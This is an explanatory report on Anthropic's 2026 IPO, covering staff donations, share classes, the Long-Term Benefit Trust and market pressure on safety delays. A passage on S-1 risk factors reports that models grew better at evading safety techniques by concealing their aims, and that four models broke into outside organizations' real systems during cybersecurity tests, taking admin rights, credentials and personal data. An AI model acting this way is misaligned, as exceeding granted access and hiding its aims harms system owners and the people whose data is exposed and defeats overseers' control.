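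The cash Anthropic has already committed to charitable work is small by comparison. It includes $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### How much could reach AI safety

Staff gifts and the match come to about $66 billion at the IPO price. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz funds, has directed just over $8 billion since 2014, or nearly $700 million a year. If Anthropic's staff gave away 5% of the $66 billion each year, they would give $3.3 billion annually, almost five times Coefficient Giving's average.

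Nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety, since employees choose their own causes. If safety groups received a tenth, a share made up for illustration, they would eventually get $6.6 billion, roughly 40 times what Jaan Tallinn is known to have given them.

Causes unrelated to AI safety also expect money. In a widely read May 2026 estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe suggested that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. The philosopher Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has secured investment to supply many more phones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children.

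In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to be available for such work later. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organization might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster. Some smaller donors in the effective altruism movement have similarly argued that a dollar given before the Anthropic money arrives will achieve more than one given afterward.

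Donors also have to find good uses for a larger sum. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". An AI safety group with ten researchers can't usefully grow to a thousand within a year, because it first has to find and train the new ones.

### What the share price does to staff and their critics

Fore (2026) writes that Amodei reportedly fears AI workers are putting money before the mission, and that Anthropic now raises the subject in culture interviews with job candidates. These questions may screen out people who admit they want the money, but candidates can guess what the interviewer wants to hear.

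An employee with locked-up shares has a financial reason not to say in public that Anthropic should delay a model. Giving half of the shares away reduces that personal incentive. But if they go to a charitable cause the employee cares about, a delay might cost that cause several times what the employee would have lost.

In an online discussion of this worry, one Anthropic employee who pledged half of their shares accepted that donations that depend on Anthropic's success are a source of bias, but argued that their own shares hardly add to it. Many colleagues will give to similar causes, so the employee would want Anthropic's shares to do well for the sake of those causes even without owning any. The employee also argued that Anthropic's effect on the world matters far more to someone like them than their own wealth. This is a fair defense of the individual pledge, but it makes the company's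 problem worse. If hundreds of employees want the same charities to flourish, they share a motive to protect the share price that feels altruistic to them.

The groups that receive the money face a similar difficulty. Critics in the effective altruism and AI safety communities expect staff to favor safety research that AI companies would happily do themselves, and to give little to groups campaigning for a pause in AI development. Employees don't have to intend this. People who thought building frontier models was reckless would mostly not have joined Anthropic, so its donors are bound to be more sympathetic to frontier development than AI safety researchers as a whole. A group that wanted their support would then have a reason to soften its criticism even if no donor asked it to.

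*Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that every charity might approach Anthropic's staff directly, which makes sense for each charity but could overwhelm the staff. Some charities might also be less than honest to raise more money, which the post argues would damage the trust that lets grant recipients speak frankly to funders.

Dependence on the share price is easier to fix than dependence on the donors' opinions. While the charitable accounts hold Anthropic stock, a 50% fall in its price would halve the money they have for every group they support. The Wild Animal Initiative's director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, a lesson many of them learned from their experience with Bankman-Fried in 2022. Relying on Anthropic's thousands of staff donors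 carries a similar risk, because their wealth is in the same stock.

The one argument for keeping the shares is that Anthropic's price will probably rise if AI advances quickly, so safety groups would have more money when they needed it most. That argument fails in the case that matters most to those groups, because if a Claude model caused a serious accident, demand for safety work would jump and the shares would probably fall. An account that sells its shares soon after the lock-up ends and holds a mix of other investments avoids that risk. Its grants would depend much less on how Anthropic was doing, though the employee who recommends them would probably still own shares in the company.

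## Who controls Anthropic after outside investment

Outsiders own most of Anthropic. The seven founders' shares, about 9% of the company, were worth $140 billion at the IPO price, while Amazon and Google were projected to own more than 28% between them. But the founders can win almost any shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors.

### What the law requires of directors

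The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can do a good deal for the public, but they answer to shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing him, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have had more room to refuse, because they must also weigh the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

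Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of these. Under section 365 of the state's General Corporation Law, directors satisfy the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the outcome, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. A judge applying that test looks much more at how the directors decided than at whether they were right.

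Anthropic's stated purpose is also broad. Its 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit, according to Willison (2026). A board could use either wording to justify releasing a model that speeds up medical research, or withholding the same model because it could help someone make a weapon.

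Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, though a member of the public harmed by a model may have other legal claims. Section 367 also sets a minimum stake, which several shareholders can reach together. In a private company, it is 2% of the shares, or $19.3 billion of stock at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. In a listed company, it is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the IPO price, $2 million of stock is about 24,000 shares.

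Since the listing, shareholders can bring such a case much more easily, though their odds of winning have not improved. Shareholders of other PBCs have hardly ever sued on these grounds, so Delaware judges have had few chances to explain what counts as a failure to balance. The test would be equally lenient toward directors whether a shareholder thought Anthropic was taking too many risks or giving up too much profit.

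Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation isn't necessarily permanent. Delaware law lets a company drop that status with the board's approval and a majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more.

### The five classes of shares

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders, earlier investors | one per share, but at most 49.9% of the total | yes |
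| N | strategic partners, the Public Benefit Fund | none, except where the law requires | yes |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | elects and removes four of seven directors | no |
| F | a company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% on most other matters | no |
| E | staff other than the founders | certain limited matters | no |

Class A is the stock the public can buy. Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." put to shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

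Class N shares have the same financial rights. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to outsiders, the sale would create new votes, but the 49.9% would be split among more shares and the founders would keep their majority.

Class T gives the trust its power over the board, and no vote on other matters that go to shareholders generally.

The single Class F share gains votes as the number of Class A shares grows. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another 5 billion Class A shares, that total would rise to about 15.06 billion. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their majority is somewhat larger than 50.1%.

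A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide most shareholder votes, including the election of three directors, and the trust would still elect the other four.

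According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Class E gives staff a vote on specified protections. It matters mainly as a check on changes to the trust.

Extra votes for founders are common at technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders usually lose their extra votes as they sell the shares that carry them, but Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares and keep the Class F vote.

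Anthropic's founders got supervoting power late, as the company was preparing its IPO. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra votes, and that the purpose was to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic had by then raised nearly all its private money, so investors had been willing to value the company at $965 billion before the founders had a guaranteed majority.

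### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust into its Series A documents in 2021 and created the current one when its Series C closed in 2023. Anthropic explained that year that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Being a public benefit corporation allows directors to weigh other interests but gives them no incentive to do so. Directors chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company would have that incentive.

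*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as a "purpose trust", which means its trustees serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. Anthropic picked the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

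By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January, but he was not on Lichtenberg's October list.

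Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the appointments support him. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, had founded a research organization devoted to AI alignment, while none of the four trustees in October had made a career in that field. Trustees can choose good directors without being AI researchers, but they need to recognize when a director is wrong about a technical danger.

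The trust has also been slow to use its power over the board. Under the 2021 plan, it could have elected its first director in 2023, but it elected no one until 2024, when it chose the software executive Jay Kreps. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

For more than four months, while Anthropic prepared its IPO and signed some of its largest contracts, that vacancy left the trust without the board majority it was entitled to. The trust had elected three of the six directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so he would normally have decided the matter if the two groups had disagreed.

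### Who can change the trust

Under the 2023 rules, the trustees could change the trust with the shareholders' agreement. Until the trust gained the right to elect a board majority, they could also do so with the directors' agreement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental arrangement and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

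*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws attention to the provision for a supermajority of shareholders to override the trust. If shareholders can abolish the trust when it opposes them, its independence depends on how hard that supermajority is to assemble. Outsiders could not judge this because the trust agreement was private. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust and concluded that the mechanism must be in the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that found a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

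The IPO changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees do so together. That would make it harder for outside investors to remove the trust against the founders' wishes, but it also gave the founders, with employees' support, a way to overrule the one body meant to be independent of them.

### Three disputes

Suppose Anthropic delays a model because of a worrying safety test, sales suffer, and shareholders want it released. If the founders and the board want the delay, the shareholders probably can't overturn it. The founders have enough votes to defeat them even if every other shareholder votes for release. Shareholders can also sue, but the directors would probably win if they had considered the cost of the delay and recorded their reasons. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic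 has warned share buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests".

A disagreement inside the company would be harder to settle. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain if Anthropic missed a revenue target. If Amodei wanted to release a model, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three to stop him, but only if the trust had filled all four seats and all four directors agreed. The trustees couldn't order a delay themselves, because they have no authority over strategy or daily management.

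In a second case, the trustees decide that a director they elected is ignoring a serious danger. They can remove and replace that director, and shareholders ordinarily can't vote to stop them. However, loops thinks a private voting agreement might restrict the trustees' choices.

The trust can't remove the three directors whom shareholders elect, two of whom are the Amodeis. But boards choose chief executives, so the four directors chosen by the trust could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei from that job even if he kept his board seat.

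OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors had the formal power to fire him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem, and the trust's opponents would also have a legal way to weaken it.

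In the third case, the founders and staff want to reduce the trust's powers. If Mowshowitz is right, they succeed when they act together. The founders need the staff's support, so the staff are the trust's main protection. That protection may be weak, since employees work for the founders and own a great deal of stock. But many joined because of the company's mission, and they might refuse to weaken a body that was defending it.

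The founders also have to agree with one another to control the outcome. If they split without a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favored a proposal, 70% of Class F votes would too, and the proposal would pass an ordinary vote. Public shareholders, who can't outvote united founders, would then decide the result.

### Capital without formal control

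Anthropic has taken outside investors' money without giving them voting control. When it created a board seat for investors in 2023, it said this would keep their views represented "into the future". The IPO appears to have ended that arrangement, reducing outside investors' formal power just as they were providing the most money. Class F and Class A holders now elect all three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and the founders have most of those votes.

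Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Anthropic's governance protects that mission from shareholders much more than from the founders. The founders can refuse if investors demand a dangerous release, but if the founders want the release, only the trust's directors are in a position to stop them, and the founders may be able to win over the staff and change the trust.

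Critics also point out that the trust has appointed directors but is not publicly known to have removed one or opposed a major decision. Defenders can answer that Anthropic intended this. In 2023 the company said it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and that the trust's main concern would be extreme events. A trust working as planned could therefore have the same public record as a powerless one, so the lack of known interventions is weak evidence for either side.

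The empty board seat is better evidence. Trustees who expect to act only in an emergency need their directors in place before it begins, but Anthropic's trustees left themselves without a majority of the board for months. The trust's power over the board is real, as its defenders say, but the trustees have yet to show that they would use it against the founders. If the founders don't expect them to use it, the founders have little reason to compromise.

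### Influence without votes

A supplier or investor can influence Anthropic without a vote if it controls something the company needs. Google has promised about $10 billion more, but the money depends partly on revenue. Delaying a model could therefore cost Anthropic some of that financing as well as sales, which gives it a reason to release the model even if Google doesn't ask it to.

Broadcom has several kinds of influence over Anthropic. It leases equipment to the company, finances the rent, and bought about $1 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). If Anthropic needed easier terms on its leases or loans, Broadcom could ask for something in return, and Anthropic might find that request harder to refuse than a shareholder resolution.

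Investors can also refuse to buy more shares. For now that threat is weak, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the suppliers' purchase, on top of its earlier savings. If it keeps expanding its computing at this pace, it will have to raise money again, and the terms will depend partly on whether investors trust the founders with that much control.

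## The stock market listing and pressure from public shareholders

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but since November 19, 2026, they have been able to sell their shares within seconds on the Nasdaq. Their trading sets the share price, which affects what Anthropic's staff earn and what its next capital will cost.

### From the confidential draft to the first weeks of trading

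On June 1, 2026, four days after announcing its Series H, Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator (Anthropic, 2026). A confidential draft lets a company answer the regulator's questions before rivals and reporters can read its accounts. Anthropic said the filing "gives us the option to go public" and that any sale of shares would depend on market conditions.

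At the start of September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the public version of the filing could appear the following week. Anthropic filed it on October 26. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results, and *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC's report that growth had slowed. The amendment still left the price and number of shares blank. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026), banks then received a copy listing about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, and Anthropic told them the figures were wrong.

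On November 10 Anthropic (2026) published the actual terms, 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and began its roadshow, the meetings where a company presents itself to potential investors. AllMind explains that a company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow, so Anthropic could not have started sooner.

*Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the price range valued Anthropic at $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion and that individual investors were to get 20% of the offering. Some people had talked of $2 trillion a few weeks earlier, but AI shares had since fallen, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then raised both the price and the number of shares. On November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83, above the range, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic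 prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026).

Reports of how much the IPO raised differ because some count only Anthropic's proceeds and some leave out shares sold later. The amounts below are before the banks' fees.

| | Shares sold | Buyers paid | Anthropic received | Existing holders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At pricing, November 18 | 980 million | $81.3 billion | $79.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
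| At closing, November 20 | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion | $91.6 billion | $2.0 billion |

The second row includes 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic reported that they bought all of them. SpaceX's June listing had raised $85.7 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. Anthropic's total at pricing was lower, but the extra shares gave it a clear claim to the record. Dina also reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. Together they accounted for over a quarter of the stock sold by existing holders.

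The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts the company's value at $1.3 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion at pricing despite the higher share price. The lower figure includes only shares Anthropic had already issued, while the $1.5 trillion also includes shares it may have to issue later, for example to staff who hold options.

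If Anthropic had sold its shares at the first day's closing price, it would have received about $15.6 billion more. But on the morning of November 24 the shares traded at $82.78, below the $83 IPO price for the first time, so it is far from clear that Anthropic sold them too cheaply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that they closed at $91.88 on December 4. They gained 11% that day, so they must have closed just below the IPO price the day before.

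These prices are weak evidence about Anthropic itself. The whole stock market was falling in late November, and only about a tenth of the company's issued shares were free to trade. Anthropic had also not yet published a quarterly report as a listed company. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012, and that was a poor guide to the company's future.

### Why a company with $131 billion listed

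Kedrosky (2026) calls Anthropic "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig" in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. Anthropic earned $1.1 billion of interest on its savings in the first half of 2026, more than its operating loss, so it needs a reason to ask the public for another $91.6 billion.

Anthropic gave no reason for listing in its June announcement. Days later, Daniela Amodei said that training AI models takes a great deal of capital and that the public market suits this need. Her explanation fits the company's projected losses. If sales stayed at the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would lose about $68 billion a year from October 2027. The money from the IPO and the suppliers' $26 billion purchase would cover those losses for about 21 months, or for 14 months if sales fell by half. Anthropic's largest private round had raised only $65 billion, so private investors might not have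 supplied this much at once. A listed company can also sell more shares later without negotiating a new round.

The timing of the listing is harder to explain by Anthropic's need to pay its bills. On the same assumptions, it could have paid everything it owed until about the middle of 2028 without listing, even if its sales had halved. It sold shares anyway, in a month when AI shares were falling and at a valuation a quarter below the $2 trillion that people had recently discussed. OpenAI had filed its own draft in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed its plans, NPR reports. Anthropic may have feared that the market would get worse, but it could have waited if it cared only about raising capital cheaply.

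Staff and early investors had less reason to wait. NPR puts the staff's combined equity at $232 billion. The largest private sale Anthropic had planned for them, in February, would have let them sell at most $6 billion of shares, or under 3% of that. Only a public market could absorb much more. In June, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described the company as having "more money than it can spend" and said its backers were probably planning the year's "biggest AI liquidity party". Venture funds eventually have to return cash to their own investors, which is difficult when they hold shares they can't easily sell.

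Staff and investors wanted to sell shares, which probably helps explain why Anthropic listed in 2026 instead of arranging another private round. Existing holders provided only 2% of the shares in the offering, but selling more would have competed with Anthropic's own sale, and they will be able to sell on the exchange as the lock-up ends. Anthropic's future bills best explain how much it raised.

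### How the market could affect a decision to delay

If a worrying test led Anthropic to hold back a finished model for three months, shareholders couldn't forbid the delay, but some would probably sell their shares. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will pay no dividends, so shareholders profit only if the price rises. Index funds wouldn't sell over the delay, because they hold whatever is in the index. Dina cites an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered in the IPO.

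A lower share price would influence the decision partly through its effect on employees. Before the listing, they learned what their shares were worth every few months, from a funding round or a tender offer. Now they can check at any time during the trading day. A 10% fall would cost them about $23 billion on paper, or $4.4 million each on average, though early employees own far more than recent ones. Anthropic would also have to issue more shares to pay people the same amount. Paying someone $200,000 in stock takes about 2,400 shares at $83 each and twice as many at half that price. Managers would know this when they discussed the delay, and so would the researchers whose test results had prompted it.

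The effect would be softened because long-serving employees would remain very rich after a 10% fall, and many have pledged part of their shares. Jacob Coxon's resignation over safety in September also suggests that some staff would object more to a rushed release than to a lower share price. An executive worried about losing researchers therefore has reasons both for and against delaying a release.

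The delay would have a modest effect on future fundraising. If Anthropic wanted $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would have to sell 3.2% of itself. If the delay had cut the valuation by a fifth, it would have to sell 4%. Most owners could accept the difference. The effect would be much larger if investors decided that Anthropic would keep giving up revenue, or if the delay came while all AI shares were collapsing. Anthropic can wait for a better price because it has about $250 billion after the November sales, before fees and the autumn's spending. It would have much less freedom to wait if it had already spent that money. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports a warning that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others, so a company short of cash could not safely leave even one large bill unpaid.

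Quarterly reporting can pressure Anthropic to release models sooner. As a private company, it showed its figures to selected investors who could seldom sell quickly. It must now publish them every three months. If managers expected a new model to bring in $3 billion in its first quarter (an invented figure), a three-month delay would leave all of that revenue out of the quarter's report. They might be tempted to shorten the tests so that the model could bring in some revenue before the quarter ended. Announcing the delay and the reason for it immediately would help, since investors could then treat the $3 billion as postponed. Investors would find that harder to believe if a rival were winning those customers in the meantime.

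Analysts turn investors' expectations into published forecasts. Three brokers, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, began covering Anthropic on November 24 with positive views and price targets of up to $150. None was among the 22 banks that sold the IPO, whose analysts usually wait a few weeks to publish. If analysts forecast that a company's sales will grow by a third and they grow by only a quarter, its shares can fall. Anthropic is especially exposed to this because its shares traded at about 40 times the past year's sales. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook said that at this price "the growth plan is largely priced in" (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026).

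Anthropic doesn't have to publish forecasts, and it could tell analysts from the start that safety tests determine its release dates. Analysts who believed this would allow for delays in their own forecasts. They are more likely to believe it after Anthropic has delayed a release, so the first delay may be the most expensive.

US securities law lets shareholders sue over misleading statements, but it leaves the company to decide when to release a model. Suppose a test goes badly in January, an executive says in February that the model is on schedule, and Anthropic announces a delay in March. If the shares fall, investors can sue over the February statement. Accurate statements are the best defense. A rushed release could also lead to a lawsuit if Anthropic had described its testing as thorough and a serious accident then showed otherwise.

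The greater danger from lawsuits may be that they discourage Anthropic from speaking openly about AI risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about these risks "may be used against us in litigation". Anthropic's case for being at the frontier depends partly on publishing what it learns about dangerous models. Lawyers trying to prevent lawsuits would advise it to publish less, or in vaguer terms, and outsiders would struggle to notice what was missing.

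### What Anthropic warned buyers about

The risk section of the S-1 is 69,800 words long. Mills compares this with 15,600 in Meta's filing and about 50,400 in the next longest technology filing she looked at.

Some of the warnings concern catastrophe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told buyers that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention". Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so the company may become less able to measure their alignment. Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

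Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

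The political warnings also describe a dispute that had already begun. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections. Nolan also lists nationalization as a political risk.

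Anthropic tells share buyers that it has a duty to balance their financial interests with its mission, and warns that its structure could lead to decisions that go against those interests even in the long term. It also admits that it depends on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

### Whether the warnings protect a costly decision

The warnings would help Anthropic defend a costly delay in court, because investors who bought shares after reading that the company might put its mission first could hardly claim it had deceived them when it did.

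The warnings could also soften the market's reaction to a delay, but only if buyers took them seriously and paid less for the shares. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less. The shares sold above the IPO's price range, at about 22 times annualized revenue, so there is no obvious sign of such a discount. Buyers may have treated the warnings as routine legal text, in which case a real delay would still surprise them.

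However, the same document protects Anthropic if it makes the opposite choice. If Anthropic delays a model and loses sales, it can cite the warning that the mission may come before profit, and if it releases the model and something terrible happens, it can cite the warning that its safeguards may fail. The disclosures therefore limit liability in both cases. They make caution easier to defend, but they do not require it or make it more likely.

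That protection has limits. US courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a risk as merely possible when it had already happened, which may be one reason Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins. The warnings also don't protect Anthropic from claims by people outside the company whom its models harm. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic listed the ways AI could harm its shareholders and left out the ways it could harm everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would cover harms such as workers losing skills because they rely on AI, a problem he says Anthropic's filing does not mention. Such a statement would be more useful for judging a public benefit corporation than more warnings for investors, though Anthropic would have the same legal reasons to word it carefully.

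Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its caution, which a company preparing investors for the expense would probably have stressed. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in even if other companies don't, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence against his view, because Anthropic had refused a powerful customer before the IPO and told investors that the refusal could keep costing them money.

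### Critics and defenders in November 2026

On the day trading began, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that Anthropic would now answer "first and foremost" to its shareholders. This is wrong about both the directors' legal duties and shareholders' voting power. The objection was stronger in June, when Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a similar warning from Harvard Law. The founders' special share has since made it much harder for outside investors to veto anything.

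Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, raises a more convincing worry. He told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". They also have the most money in Anthropic's shares. A fall in the share price would hurt them and could therefore influence their decision, even though the investors who caused it have no say. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute does not have "strong hopes" for the trust after the listing, according to interviews in The Verge quoted by Tangermann.

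Amodei answered such doubts before he rang the opening bell, promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. He said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". Anthropic's cash and voting structure make this promise easier to keep than it would be at most listed companies.

But the promise depends on the founders. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that you either trust the founders and the trust to balance society's interests "or you don't". Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion that week. A founder who lost a fifth of that would still be extraordinarily rich, so greed is a fairly weak reason to expect the founders to rush a model. Stronger reasons are the fear of losing researchers to a rival whose shares are rising, and the fear of falling behind with more than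 $100 billion of computing to pay for each year.

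## Whether the need for money changed Anthropic's conduct

Anthropic raises money to stay at the frontier, and argues that it stays there for the sake of safety. If the need for money had begun to outweigh safety, the change should show in decisions where the two conflicted. Each such decision can be assessed by asking what Anthropic had said beforehand, what it did, what the choice cost or earned, how close the company was to a raise, and what else could explain the choice.

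The timing of a decision relative to a raise is the weakest of these tests, because Anthropic has nearly always been raising money. Between March 2025 and November 2026 it announced seven large raises, about one every three months. By a rough count, a decision made on a random day in that period had a 70% chance of falling within six weeks of one. A magazine profile reposted on Readwise describes Amodei closing the round that valued Anthropic at over $60 billion while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release. With raises this frequent, that overlap is weak evidence that the round influenced the release.

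A better test is how much Anthropic could foresee a decision costing when it made it. Giving up money is also stronger evidence of restraint when the company badly needs it.

### The early assurance and Claude 3

Some early supporters say Anthropic's leaders gave them the impression that the company would stay a little behind the best models. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. On March 4, 2024, it released Claude 3 and advertised the largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

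Anthropic released Claude 3 within weeks of the $750 million Series D, and Amazon paid the company another $2.75 billion later that month. But Amazon had promised its money the previous September, and Menlo Ventures had been negotiating the Series D since late 2023. Claude 3 helped Anthropic win customers and later investors more than it helped secure either payment.

The decision to build such a model also came much earlier. According to TechCrunch's 2023 report on the pitch deck, Anthropic was already planning a model ten times as capable as the best one then available. So if it ever had a policy of staying behind, it had dropped it by the spring of 2023. Any of three events in the preceding six months could have changed its plans: its largest backer went bankrupt, ChatGPT became a hit, and Anthropic began looking for as much as $5 billion.

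It is also unclear how far Claude 3 pushed the frontier. GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, and two months later OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, which it had probably been preparing for much longer. The case is better evidence about Anthropic's candor. If Anthropic's leaders knew that supporters expected the company to hold back, they could have corrected that expectation before the release.

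### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published a memo from Amodei to staff about taking investment from Gulf states, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He had often warned against letting authoritarian governments control powerful AI. A year earlier, according to CNBC, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia, on national security grounds, as a buyer of FTX's stake in the company, though an Abu Dhabi fund became the largest buyer.

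Amodei acknowledged in the memo that the investments would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that he was not happy about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money.

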